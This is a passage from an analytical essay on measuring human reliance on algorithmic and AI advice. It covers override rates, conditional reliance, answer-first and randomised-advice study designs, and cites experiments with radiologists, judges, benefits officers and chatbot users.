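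Sometimes people form no recommendation of their own before seeing the AI's. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. They point out that someone still learning a subject may consult the AI before having any answer of their own. A clerk who approves files without reading them is in a similar position. For such people, d depends on what they would have decided alone, which might have been a careful answer or a guess.

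### Why more logs don't help

If the override rate is 5 percent, d could be anything from 5 to 100 percent, with g rising from 0 to 0.95 to match. A larger log only makes the estimate of the override rate more precise. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 0.04 with a million, but all three officials in the table would fit the larger log as well as the smaller one.

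The override log does limit how often someone could have surrendered their judgment. If someone overrides 40 percent of outputs, and never overrides one they agree with, they disagreed with at least 40 percent of outputs and gave up their own answer in at most 60 percent of disagreements. These limits are much less informative when the override rate is low, which is when people worry most about surrendered judgment.

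Economists have the same problem when they study persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. For example, the action could be voting Republican and the message Fox News. The definition leaves out people who would have voted Republican anyway, since reaching them is "preaching to the converted". But nobody can observe how the same person votes both with and without watching Fox News. Conditional reliance has the same form, with giving the algorithm's answer in place of voting Republican.

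Jun and Lee show what would fill the gap. Suppose an agency randomly assigns some staff to decide without seeing the algorithm's output, and their decisions match it 50 percent of the time. Staff who see it match it 95 percent of the time. If seeing the output never pushes anyone away from it, then:

g = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.9

If the first group had also matched the output 95 percent of the time, g would be 0. So the agency needs both a comparison group and an assumption, and it can't get either from the log of assisted decisions. If some staff never look at the output, the calculation gives only a minimum for how often the output would change the answers of people who did look.

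Borrowing a value of d from other research doesn't help much either. Across the ten datasets pooled in *Beyond AI advice*, the rate at which people judging without help disagreed with the AI ranged from 22 percent (classifying book reviews) to 49 percent (spotting fake hotel reviews). With an override rate of 5 percent, the first figure would imply a g of 0.77 and the second 0.90.

The same datasets suggest that g can also be much lower. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. This gives a g of about 0.29 and an override rate of about 24 percent. But these people were participants in experiments, so their g is weak evidence of what g would be for a clerk with a queue to clear and a supervisor.

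### Overrides by reflex

People can also reject outputs that they agree with, or would agree with if they read them. Let e be the probability of this. The formula becomes:

override rate = d(1 − g) + (1 − d)e

*Beyond AI advice* assumes that e is zero, meaning that nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them. This seems reasonable in an experiment where people have just typed the same answer as the AI, but it is a bad assumption for a doctor who dismisses every alert on sight.

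A high override rate is therefore ambiguous too. Suppose two reviewers each reject half of an algorithm's yes-or-no recommendations. The first rejects exactly the ones they disagree with (d = 50 percent, g = 0, e = 0). The second would disagree with only 10 percent, but rejects half of all recommendations regardless of their content (d = 10 percent, g = 0.5, e = 0.5). Of all the recommendations, the second reviewer rejects 5 percent that they would have disagreed with and 45 percent that they would have agreed with.

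For yes-or-no decisions, 1 − g − e is the probability that a person overrides when their independent judgment differs from the output, minus the probability that they override when it matches. It is 1 for the first reviewer and 0 for the second, as well as for the reviewer who rejects a recommendation whenever a die lands on six and the doctor who dismisses everything. The last two override about 17 and 100 percent of the time, so neither a low nor a high override rate shows whether the person's own judgment affected the decision.

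*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations check how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why they reject them, and how much time they spend reviewing. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and that somebody also has to review individual cases.

### Why people agree

In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on image concerns at work, workers made a choice before seeing an AI's recommendation, so that the researchers could tell whether it had influenced them. "Influenced" covers several possibilities, which have different implications for control:

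| Reason for agreeing | What it implies for control |
|---|---|
| Concurrence | The person usually has control, unless they would have given way in a disagreement |
| Considered deference | The person controls the policy of following the algorithm, but not the individual decision |
| Surrendered judgment | The person controls neither |
| Fear of blame | The person has a view, but acts on it only when they are very sure |
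| Lack of time | The person has little control now, but might regain it with fewer cases |
| Advice that guided attention | The decision depends on the person's view, which the algorithm partly shaped |

Fear of blame can make people follow advice they think is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient just over 56 percent of the time when nobody mentioned AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

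A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report a bleed that they can't see. Grayson Baird, who worked on this research, says that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He was discussing a later experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75 percent of its 282 participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if they had also read it beforehand. A hospital that records a first reading might therefore reduce the pressure to agree as well as learn what its radiologists think. Both experiments asked members of the public about imaginary cases, so they show that radiologists have reason to fear blame, but don't measure how often that fear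 leads them to agree.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this kind of pressure as a penalty for deviating from a recommendation. Suppose a doctor would normally order a scan when the chance of a bleed is above 5 percent. If the software recommends a scan, skipping it becomes riskier for the doctor, who now skips it only when the chance is below 1 percent. A patient with a 3 percent chance gets a scan that the doctor thinks is unnecessary, and the log shows agreement. The doctor's beliefs about the patient haven't changed. The doctor also keeps some judgment, and would still send a patient with a 0.5 percent chance home without a scan.

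Concern about blame can also make people more lenient. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) suggests this happened with Kentucky bail judges, because a lenient recommendation reduced the blame they would face for a mistake.

Agreement caused by lack of time looks much the same in a log but, as with Poland's job-centre clerks, has a different remedy. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure, though they were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessments. Some hurried officials presumably skim every case and spend their time on the few that look odd, so they would retain judgment over those and very little over the rest.

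### Advice that changes where people look

An algorithm can influence someone's view of a case while they are still forming it. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading breast scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The radiologists looked directly at 9.5 percent of the breast area with AI support and 11.1 percent without it. With support, they spent longer on the region containing the lesion (5.4 seconds against 4.4), though total reading time did not differ detectably. They were also better at telling scans with cancer from those without.

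This is good for patients if the AI marks the right places. It also means a radiologist who agrees with the AI may have examined the scan carefully and concluded that there was one tumour, while looking less at the area where a second might have been. The conclusion is the radiologist's own, but it is less independent than it would have been without the AI.

AI support doesn't always narrow what people examine. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they then looked at more of the lungs. Coverage rose by 10.5 percentage points, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image. The result is tentative because there were only three readers, and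 all of them read the X-rays with boxes first, so some of the extra time may have come from seeing the images for the first time. Whether advice narrows the search probably depends on the task and on how the software displays the advice.

### Why people override

Judges' overrides are also hard to interpret. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that it is unclear whether overrides add private information or bring back human bias and mistakes.

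The most reassuring cause of an override is that the person read the case differently. A caseworker who hears fear in a caller's voice and investigates despite a low risk score has plainly retained judgment, even if the fear had an innocent explanation.

People can also agree with the algorithm about the facts but apply a different threshold. Suppose software recommends jail before trial for anyone with at least a 20 percent risk of reoffending, but a judge thinks jail is justified only above 30 percent. The judge will override the recommendation for everyone with a risk from 20 to 30 percent, and could do so without reading their case files. This judge controls the standard, which is arguably the most important part of the decision, but does not assess individual cases, much like someone who practises considered deference.

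Accuracy can't settle whether overrides of this kind are mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from a randomized trial of a pretrial risk assessment. It found that the judge's decisions were better than the recommendations unless a bad outcome after release was treated as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. Someone who gives public safety enough weight could therefore conclude from the same overrides that the judge should have followed the recommendations.

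People sometimes override advice out of habit, without assessing it, as when doctors dismiss alerts on sight. They can also override it because they worry about how they will be seen. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time and that the researchers were tracking how often they adopted its recommendations. A worker who didn't want to look dependent on the AI might have kept a first answer that they no longer believed.

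An overall override rate can hide prejudice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges follow risk assessments inconsistently for different types of defendants, and that one tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release in Kentucky. A judge who overrides 10 of 100 jail recommendations for white defendants and 2 of 100 for Black defendants has an override rate of 6 percent, the same as a judge who overrides 6 of 100 in each group. The prejudiced judge may well have retained judgment, because a different view of a defendant would have led to a different decision. The prejudice is a reason to object to the judge's decisions, but not to attribute them to the algorithm.

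### Agreeing for different reasons

A person and an algorithm can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to AI advisors when this happens. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three advisors. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first advisor recommended the party because going would show care. The second also recommended the party, but its reason was that going would strengthen the person's reputation. The third appealed to care but recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

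When participants were asked which advisor they would consult about a similar decision, they chose the third type in 40 percent of cases, the advisor that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured in 31 percent, and the one that matched only the decision in 29 percent. So people don't seem to judge an advisor simply by whether it recommends what they would have done. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, and measured which advisor people chose rather than whether the advice changed anyone's decision.

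If someone has already decided to go to the party out of affection, and the second advisor tells them to go for the sake of their reputation, this should count as concurrence, because their own assessment supports going. Requiring the reasons to match would exclude some of the best examples of independent judgment. A caseworker who investigates because of what a teacher said, when the risk score was high because of old records, has a separate basis for the same decision.

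The difference in reasons still matters when circumstances change. If no colleagues will be at the next party, the advisor that prioritizes reputation will presumably recommend staying home, while the person will still want to go. A long run of agreement can therefore end suddenly without the person having become any more independent.

Reasons also matter when they are part of the decision. Suppose a clerk refuses a benefit because a document is missing, but approves the software's letter, which gives the applicant's income as the reason. The clerk concurred with the refusal but surrendered judgment about the explanation, and the applicant may appeal on the wrong point. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, so this may be an easy mistake to make.

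Conversely, a user may accept a language model's argument but reject its recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether that user has relied on the model. An agreement rate would count this as a rejection, although the argument may have changed how the user thought about the whole problem.

In new tasks, participants declined all three advisors in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, but in 38 percent of choices about which to let act for them. Many people apparently want to hear an AI's view, even a contrary one, but make the decision themselves. Someone who seeks out an advisor that tends to disagree with them will have a higher d, and so a higher override rate at the same g.

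### Would knowing g settle it?

Even an accurate measurement of g would not show whether a person had kept control. Suppose a hospital finds that g is 0.9 for each of two radiologists. When the software flags a fracture that the first one missed, she looks at the image again, usually sees a faint line, and changes her report. When it flags one that the second missed, he changes his report without looking again.

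Both radiologists abandon their first answer in nine disagreements out of ten, so 1 − g − e is low for both. But the first radiologist has retained her judgment, because her final report depends on what she sees when she looks again. If she saw an intact bone, she would say so. A high g may mean only that the software is good at pointing out things she can then confirm herself.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence and may come to believe them, and normative influence, in which people go along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. Normative influence is more likely when others are watching. The paper notes that studies that count how often an answer flips don't necessarily show which kind of influence changed it.

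In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants who saw predictions from five AIs switched their answers most often when all five agreed, which the paper interprets as strong conformity pressure. But relying on the consensus also improved accuracy in two of the three tasks. The switch fraction would rise whether participants felt pressured by five matching predictions or reasonably treated them as better evidence than a split panel.

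Even informational influence doesn't guarantee that someone has reassessed the case. The second radiologist may sincerely believe there is a fracture because he thinks the software is usually right. This counts as deference if he has checked the software's record, and as surrendered judgment if he has never thought about its reliability. His answer would differ from his colleague's only if the software flagged a bone that was clearly intact.

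## Recording the person's judgment before or without the advice

A hospital can't calculate g for either radiologist unless it knows what they would have reported without the software. It can ask them for an answer before showing the advice, withhold the advice in a random sample of cases, or have a second person decide the same cases without the advice.

### What each design measures

Recording the person's answer before showing the advice gives the most detail. Suppose an officer checks 100 benefit claims and enters a decision on each before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. The officer disagrees with the algorithm on 30 claims and switches to its answer on 15 of those. Then d, the rate of disagreement, is 30 percent, and g, the share of disagreements in which the officer switches, is 50 percent. The agency also knows which 15 decisions changed. This method adds a step to every claim,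 though the agency could ask for first answers on only some of them.

In the second design, the agency runs the algorithm on every claim but hides its output on a random sample. The share of decisions in that sample that differ from the hidden output is an estimate of d. Jun and Lee's method then gives g by comparing the agreement rates with and without advice. Officers don't have to decide any claim twice, but the result is an average, so it doesn't identify the claims on which the officer gave way.

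Withholding advice may also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on this with an AI financial adviser. In one condition, the AI gives advice on only six of eight tasks, chosen at random. Its advice is always correct, so any difference in acceptance must come from how people respond to the missing advice. If staff assumed that an algorithm gave advice only when its confidence was high, they would probably follow it more often than they normally do. Telling them that advice is withheld at random should help prevent this.

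A comparison with unadvised cases can also show that people had no view before the advice. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people are less willing to suspend judgment when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. If a form requires a yes or no before the advice, a person with no view has to guess. A coin-flip guess would differ from the algorithm's answer half the time on average, and switching to that answer would look like giving up a judgment when the person had only guessed. The form should therefore allow "don't know" as a first answer.

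Adding a blind second reviewer, who never sees the algorithm's output, costs more but doesn't change the first reviewer's work. Suppose the blind reviewer disagrees with the algorithm on 20 of 100 claims, while the first reviewer, who saw the output, overrode it on 4. If the first reviewer working alone would have disagreed with the algorithm as often as the blind reviewer did, d is 20 percent and g is 0.8.

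This works for the average but not for individual claims, because two people often disagree even without an algorithm. The first reviewer accepted the output on at least 16 of the 20 claims that the blind reviewer disputed. The first reviewer might have sided with the algorithm anyway on 8 of those, so an auditor who treated all 16 as surrendered judgment would be wrong about half of them. The agency would need two blind reviewers on some claims to find out how often reviewers disagree without the algorithm.

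### Who was right in the disagreements

The switch fraction estimates g directly because it divides switches by initial disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports it alongside the agreement fraction, another name for the agreement rate. A study's denominator needs checking, because Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If that means all decisions, the benefits officer's figure is 0.15 instead of 0.5, and it would fall further if the officer disagreed less often, even with g unchanged.

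Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where they were right and the advice was wrong. Suppose a later audit establishes the correct decision on each of the officer's 100 claims:

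| First answer | Advice | Claims | Switched | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Same as the advice | Same as the first answer | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Relative AI reliance is 11/20, or 0.55, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 0.60. The agreement fraction is 0.85, because 70 answers matched the advice from the start and another 15 changed to match it.

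Both measures leave out initial agreements, of which there are 70 here. Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also exclude them. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed, includes them. It counts a person as relying too much on the AI whenever the person's final answer and the AI's are both wrong, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. A high rate of "over-reliance" in those studies is therefore poor evidence that people gave up their own judgment.

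Someone who switches in 30 percent of disagreements regardless of who is right will have a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. The two measures always add up to 1 for a person who can't tell good advice from bad, and to more than 1 for a person who can, such as the officer, whose sum is 1.15.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. They selected the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. When participants who saw only the verdict disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 30 percent of the time when it was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues report these results as a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72, the share of disagreements in which people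 kept their own answer when the AI was wrong. They take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI did a little better, switching 39 percent of the time when it was right and 31 percent when it was wrong.

These participants kept their own answer in about 70 percent of disagreements, so the decisions remained mostly theirs. But their first answers were right only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone with so little basis for an answer could study every review closely and still have measures that add up to 1.

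### Agreement that was there from the start

*More Isn't Always Better* reports both agreement and switch fractions, which makes it possible to see how far they diverge. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. With one AI advisor, the averages were:

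| Task | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Reoffending | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Dating | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The last column is the share of final disagreements divided by the share of initial disagreements that survived. It is approximate because the other columns are averages across people.

On reoffending, participants kept their own answer in two-thirds of disagreements, although the agreement fraction was 0.80. About 70 of those 80 percentage points were there before anyone saw the advice, so the high agreement fraction is not necessarily a sign of deference. Agreement fractions also obscure differences between the tasks, because they vary by only 6 points while the switch fractions vary by 21.

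Agreement can rise without a clear change in how readily people switch to the advice. On the reoffending task, the agreement fraction was 0.85 among people who saw five AIs and 0.80 among those who saw one, a statistically significant difference. The switch fractions were 0.40 and 0.33, and that difference was not significant, so the paper does not interpret the extra agreement as extra reliance. The implied initial disagreement rate, d, is about 0.25 with five AIs, perhaps because a majority of five makes fewer mistakes and so matches people's own answers more often.

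Raees and Papangelis object that neither fraction shows whether reliance was appropriate, since neither depends on who was right. The objection is reasonable for studies of accuracy but hardly matters for control, where the switch fraction is the more useful of the two. A bigger limitation is that there are few estimates of g for people who decide cases for a living. Eight of the 22 studies in the review reported a switch fraction, but nearly all 22 relied on novices.

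### Two ways to lose accuracy

Guo and colleagues call g the reliance level. Their framework has two losses: reliance loss comes from having the wrong g, and discrimination loss comes from giving way in the wrong cases.

The benefits officer example illustrates both. Suppose the officer and the algorithm were both right on 60 of the 70 claims where they agreed. The algorithm alone would score 80, the officer alone would score 70, and the officer's final answers would score 60 + 11 + 6 = 77. Suppose also that 10 of the 30 disputed claims came with a handwritten letter that the algorithm couldn't read. The officer was right on 6 of those 10, and the algorithm was right on 16 of the other 20.

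An ideal decision-maker who knew these rates would side with the officer when there was a letter and with the algorithm when there wasn't, and would score 60 + 6 + 16 = 82. Someone who adopted the algorithm's answer 15 times, as the officer did, but only on claims without letters, would expect to be right on 12 of those 15, on 1 of the other 5 claims without letters, and on 6 of the 10 with letters, for a score of 60 + 12 + 1 + 6 = 79.

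Reliance loss is the gap between 82 and 79, the 3 points the officer would lose even if all 15 switches were perfectly placed. Discrimination loss is the gap between 79 and 77, the 2 points the officer lost by switching on the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain available from combining the two sources well, here 82 minus the algorithm's 80, to compare different tasks.

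Only the reliance level bears directly on control. Reliance loss depends on how good the algorithm is, so if an update made the algorithm more accurate, an officer who kept overriding it half the time would have a higher reliance loss but just as much control as before. Discrimination loss also mainly measures accuracy, though a low loss is some evidence that the officer looked at the claims, since someone who switched at random would be unlikely to achieve it. A high loss is only weak evidence that the officer didn't look, because careful people can be wrong about which cases they understand.

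The distinction can change what a researcher recommends. In one experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Participants did adopt the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Persuading them to override the AI more often would have made them look more independent but barely improved their scores.

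### Answering first changes how people use advice

The most serious objection to recording a first answer is that doing so may change g. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two ways of giving AI findings to veterinary radiologists. Those who saw the findings immediately made diagnoses that matched the AI's more closely, even when the AI was wrong, than those who first made a provisional assessment. They also asked for second opinions more often when they disagreed with the AI. So a hospital that measured g by asking for a first reading would probably underestimate how often its staff defer to the AI in ordinary work, where the advice is on the screen from the start.

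One explanation is that people feel committed to an answer once they have written it down. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) offers evidence for a different one. In its first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. Half saw the name of the food, wrote down an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. The other half saw a letter such as "D" in place of the name, along with six people's estimates, so they had only the advice to go on. Students who knew the food kept their first estimate in 52.5 percent of cases. Their final answers were off by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for the "blindfolded" students.

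The second experiment repeated this with 89 students but asked nobody for a first estimate, so the problem should have disappeared if writing the estimate down had caused it. The students who knew the food were again less accurate, off by 76 calories compared with 66 for the blindfolded ones. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion as soon as they know what the question is about, and favour advice close to it whether or not they have recorded it. They think commitment is unlikely to explain this, since the students answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy.

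They do accept that a wish to be consistent could be powerful when an opinion is public. A first answer that a supervisor can read is much closer to a public opinion than an estimate of the calories in an orange is. Even if recording an opinion has little effect on people who would have formed one anyway, it could have a large effect on a clerk who normally approves files unread. Being asked for a decision may make the clerk open the file, and the measured g would then reflect more care than the clerk usually takes.

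Random assignment is the best reply. Suppose the agency assigns some officers to answer first and others to see the advice with the claim. In the answer-first group, 70 percent of first answers and 85 percent of final answers match the algorithm, so g is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. In the advice-first group, 91 percent of answers match. Because chance decided who was in which group, these officers would also have matched the algorithm about 70 percent of the time if they had worked alone. If advice never pushes people away, their g is:

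(0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.7

The agency now knows that g is 0.7 in ordinary work and falls to 0.5 when people answer before seeing the advice. One group's first answers serve as the baseline for people who weren't asked to give any.

People who know they can revise an answer may put little effort into the first one, which would make d look too high. The agency could check for this by adding a third group that gets one attempt and no advice. If that group's answers were clearly more accurate, the agency would have reason to distrust the first answers as a record of judgment.

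Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants assessed defendants' risk of re-arrest, some answering before they saw the AI's advice and others only after. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the best overall rate of following the AI without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

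### First answers that earlier advice has shaped

A person's first answer on a case comes before the advice on that case, but usually after advice on many others. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) measured the effect of that earlier advice. In the study, 189 students estimated 30 distances between European capitals, the first ten without advice. For the other 20, some students received estimates from earlier participants before giving their final answer, while a control group answered twice without advice.

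In the study by Schultze and colleagues, students who received advice had become better by the second phase at the estimates they made before seeing it. Their average error on first estimates fell from 60 to 49 percent if they had the same advisor throughout and from 66 to 46 percent if the advisor varied, while the control group's rose from 65 to 70 percent. On final answers, students with advice beat the control group by 28 percentage points, but only 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice after seeing it. The rest, 83 percent of the benefit, was already in their first estimates.

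Weight of advice would have missed most of this influence because it measures only the last step. The same could happen in an office, where officers who learn from an algorithm will disagree with it less often, so d will fall and agreement will rise even if g stays the same. This needn't be a loss of control, since a person who has learned roughly how far apart European capitals are can judge the next distance for themselves, but it is more worrying if officers have learned the algorithm's mistakes.

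A second experiment, in which 132 students guessed the weights of household objects, gives some reassurance. Students whose advisor was the worst of 61 had an average error of 235 percent on their first estimates, against 199 percent for those without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers had told the students with this advisor that it ranked last, and an official who uses a tool the agency has approved has much less reason to be on guard.

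Again, a control group makes the influence measurable. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) uses a design that an employer could copy. Participants planned four events. One group of 146 received AI advice on the second and third, and another group of 154 received none. Nobody had advice on the first or fourth, so a difference between the groups on the fourth would show a lasting effect of the earlier advice. Hiding the algorithm from experienced staff for a week is less informative, because it shows what they would decide without it after years of use, but not what they would have decided if they had never had it.

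### Answers that stay the same

Suppose an officer first decides to pay a claim, the algorithm recommends refusal, and the officer still pays it. The officer may have considered the recommendation and found it unconvincing, or may have clicked past it without considering it. Guo and colleagues assume that people both make their own prediction and consult the AI's, and warn that the measured reliance level will be inaccurate if a person skips either step.

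Skipping the advice is the smaller problem for anyone interested in control. An officer who assessed the claim and ignored the algorithm has still retained judgment, though ignoring it may have been unwise. Researchers can also partly check whether people skipped the advice. The reading check in *More Isn't Always Better* shows that participants read the AI's explanation, but not that they weighed it. Confidence ratings are more useful, because someone who keeps the same answer but lowers their confidence rating from 6 to 3 has evidently taken in the contrary advice.

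Skipping the case is worse, because a careless first answer followed by an identical final one looks just like a firm judgment. Reversing the usual order, as in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's third experiment, might detect this. Students first estimated the calories in an unnamed food from five other people's opinions alone, then learned what the food was and could revise. They changed about 80 percent of their estimates, and the average gap between the two answers was 56 calories. Since the advice had stayed the same, the changes must have come mostly from what the students knew or believed about the food. An agency could ask an officer for a provisional decision from the recommendation alone, then hand over the file and see whether anything changes. This would be a bad way to handle real claims, because the officer would see the algorithm's answer first, but it could work as an occasional test.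 It would not show that the officer's contribution was worth having, since the students' average error was 64 calories before they knew what the food was and 66 afterwards.

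## Changing the advice to see whether the decision follows

An agency could also give its officers the same file with different recommendations. Suppose 200 officers each review the same benefit claim, and the agency randomly assigns each officer a software recommendation to pay or refuse it. Of the 100 officers who see a recommendation to pay, 85 pay the claim. Of the 100 who see a recommendation to refuse, 35 pay it. Because the claim was the same for everyone, the 50-point gap almost certainly comes from the recommendation.

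If nobody does the opposite of what the software recommends, about 35 percent of officers would pay the claim either way, 15 percent would refuse it either way, and 50 percent would follow either recommendation. The method can't identify the officers in the last group, but it measures the group's size without asking anyone for a first answer. It also counts officers whom the switch fraction misses because they have no disagreement to resolve. An officer who wants to pay the claim and sees a recommendation to pay still belongs in the 50 percent if they would have followed a recommendation to refuse, like the junior colleague who reads each X-ray carefully and always signs off the software's answer.

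Someone in that 50 percent may still be using their own judgment, like the radiologist who looks again whenever the software flags a fracture she missed. Suppose the claimant's income is over the limit. A recommendation to refuse could lead an officer to notice this, but an officer who follows a recommendation to pay has either not checked the income or checked and missed the problem. How officers respond to wrong advice is therefore better evidence of whether they are judging the case themselves than how they respond to right advice.

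### An assistant that was wrong at random

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, and briefly explain it.

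In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8 percent of the problems right. Another 238 people could use it. They got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5 percent right when it had the wrong one. About 40 percent of their answers therefore depended on whether the chatbot was right. They opened the chat on only about 54 percent of problems, and the chatbot can't have affected their answers to the rest, so their answers depended on the chatbot's in roughly 74 percent of consultations.

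Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates how often the chatbot led people away from a right answer, because people without it were wrong more than half the time, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, or about 27 points per consultation. So in most cases where people followed wrong advice, they would have been wrong without it.

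But by the same calculation, a correct chatbot changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 46 percent of consultations, so many people who accepted "10 cents" would probably have accepted "5 cents" just as readily.

It is harder to say how many of them had stopped judging. Someone who reads that the ball costs 5 cents can add 5 cents to $1.05, see that the total is right, and change their answer for a good reason. The same check would expose the wrong answer, so people who accepted that answer probably hadn't checked, or had checked carelessly. But the experiment didn't record their reasoning, and some may have tried to check the explanation and failed.

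People also didn't seem to notice the chatbot's wrong answers. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for those without it, and chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Deciding at random who sees the advice

An organisation that handles real applications can rarely give its staff deliberately wrong advice, but it can randomise which of them see the advice it has. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, did this with 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. Seventy-two of the evaluators were experts connected with the organisation, and the other 156 were students and recent graduates. The group screened 48 entries to a competition on fairer access to health care, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each.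 GPT-4 had recommended passing 20 of the entries and failing 28. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

Evaluators who worked without AI agreed with the hidden recommendations 54 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 73 percent when they saw the recommendation and 75 percent when they also saw the rationale. Jun and Lee's method converts these figures into conditional reliance. For the recommendation alone:

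g = (0.73 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.41

With the rationale, g is 0.46, so evaluators seem to have kept their own view in more than half of disagreements, even though they agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time.

Adding a rationale made more difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of opinion than on a factual point. On factual points, such as whether a prototype existed, g was about 0.5 with or without a rationale. On matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, g was 0.27 for the recommendation alone and 0.42 with a rationale of around 200 words. Only 24 percent of unaided evaluators agreed with GPT-4 on those entries. GPT-4's recommendations to fail an entry influenced experts and non-experts about equally.

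A higher g isn't automatically bad, because being persuaded by a good reason is a way of using judgment. But Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's rationale is plausible text rather than a report of how it reached the recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version of the research, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, while adding explanations increased compliance but brought no improvement. Evaluators with explanations were less likely to challenge the AI when an expert panel disagreed with it. The researchers attribute this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

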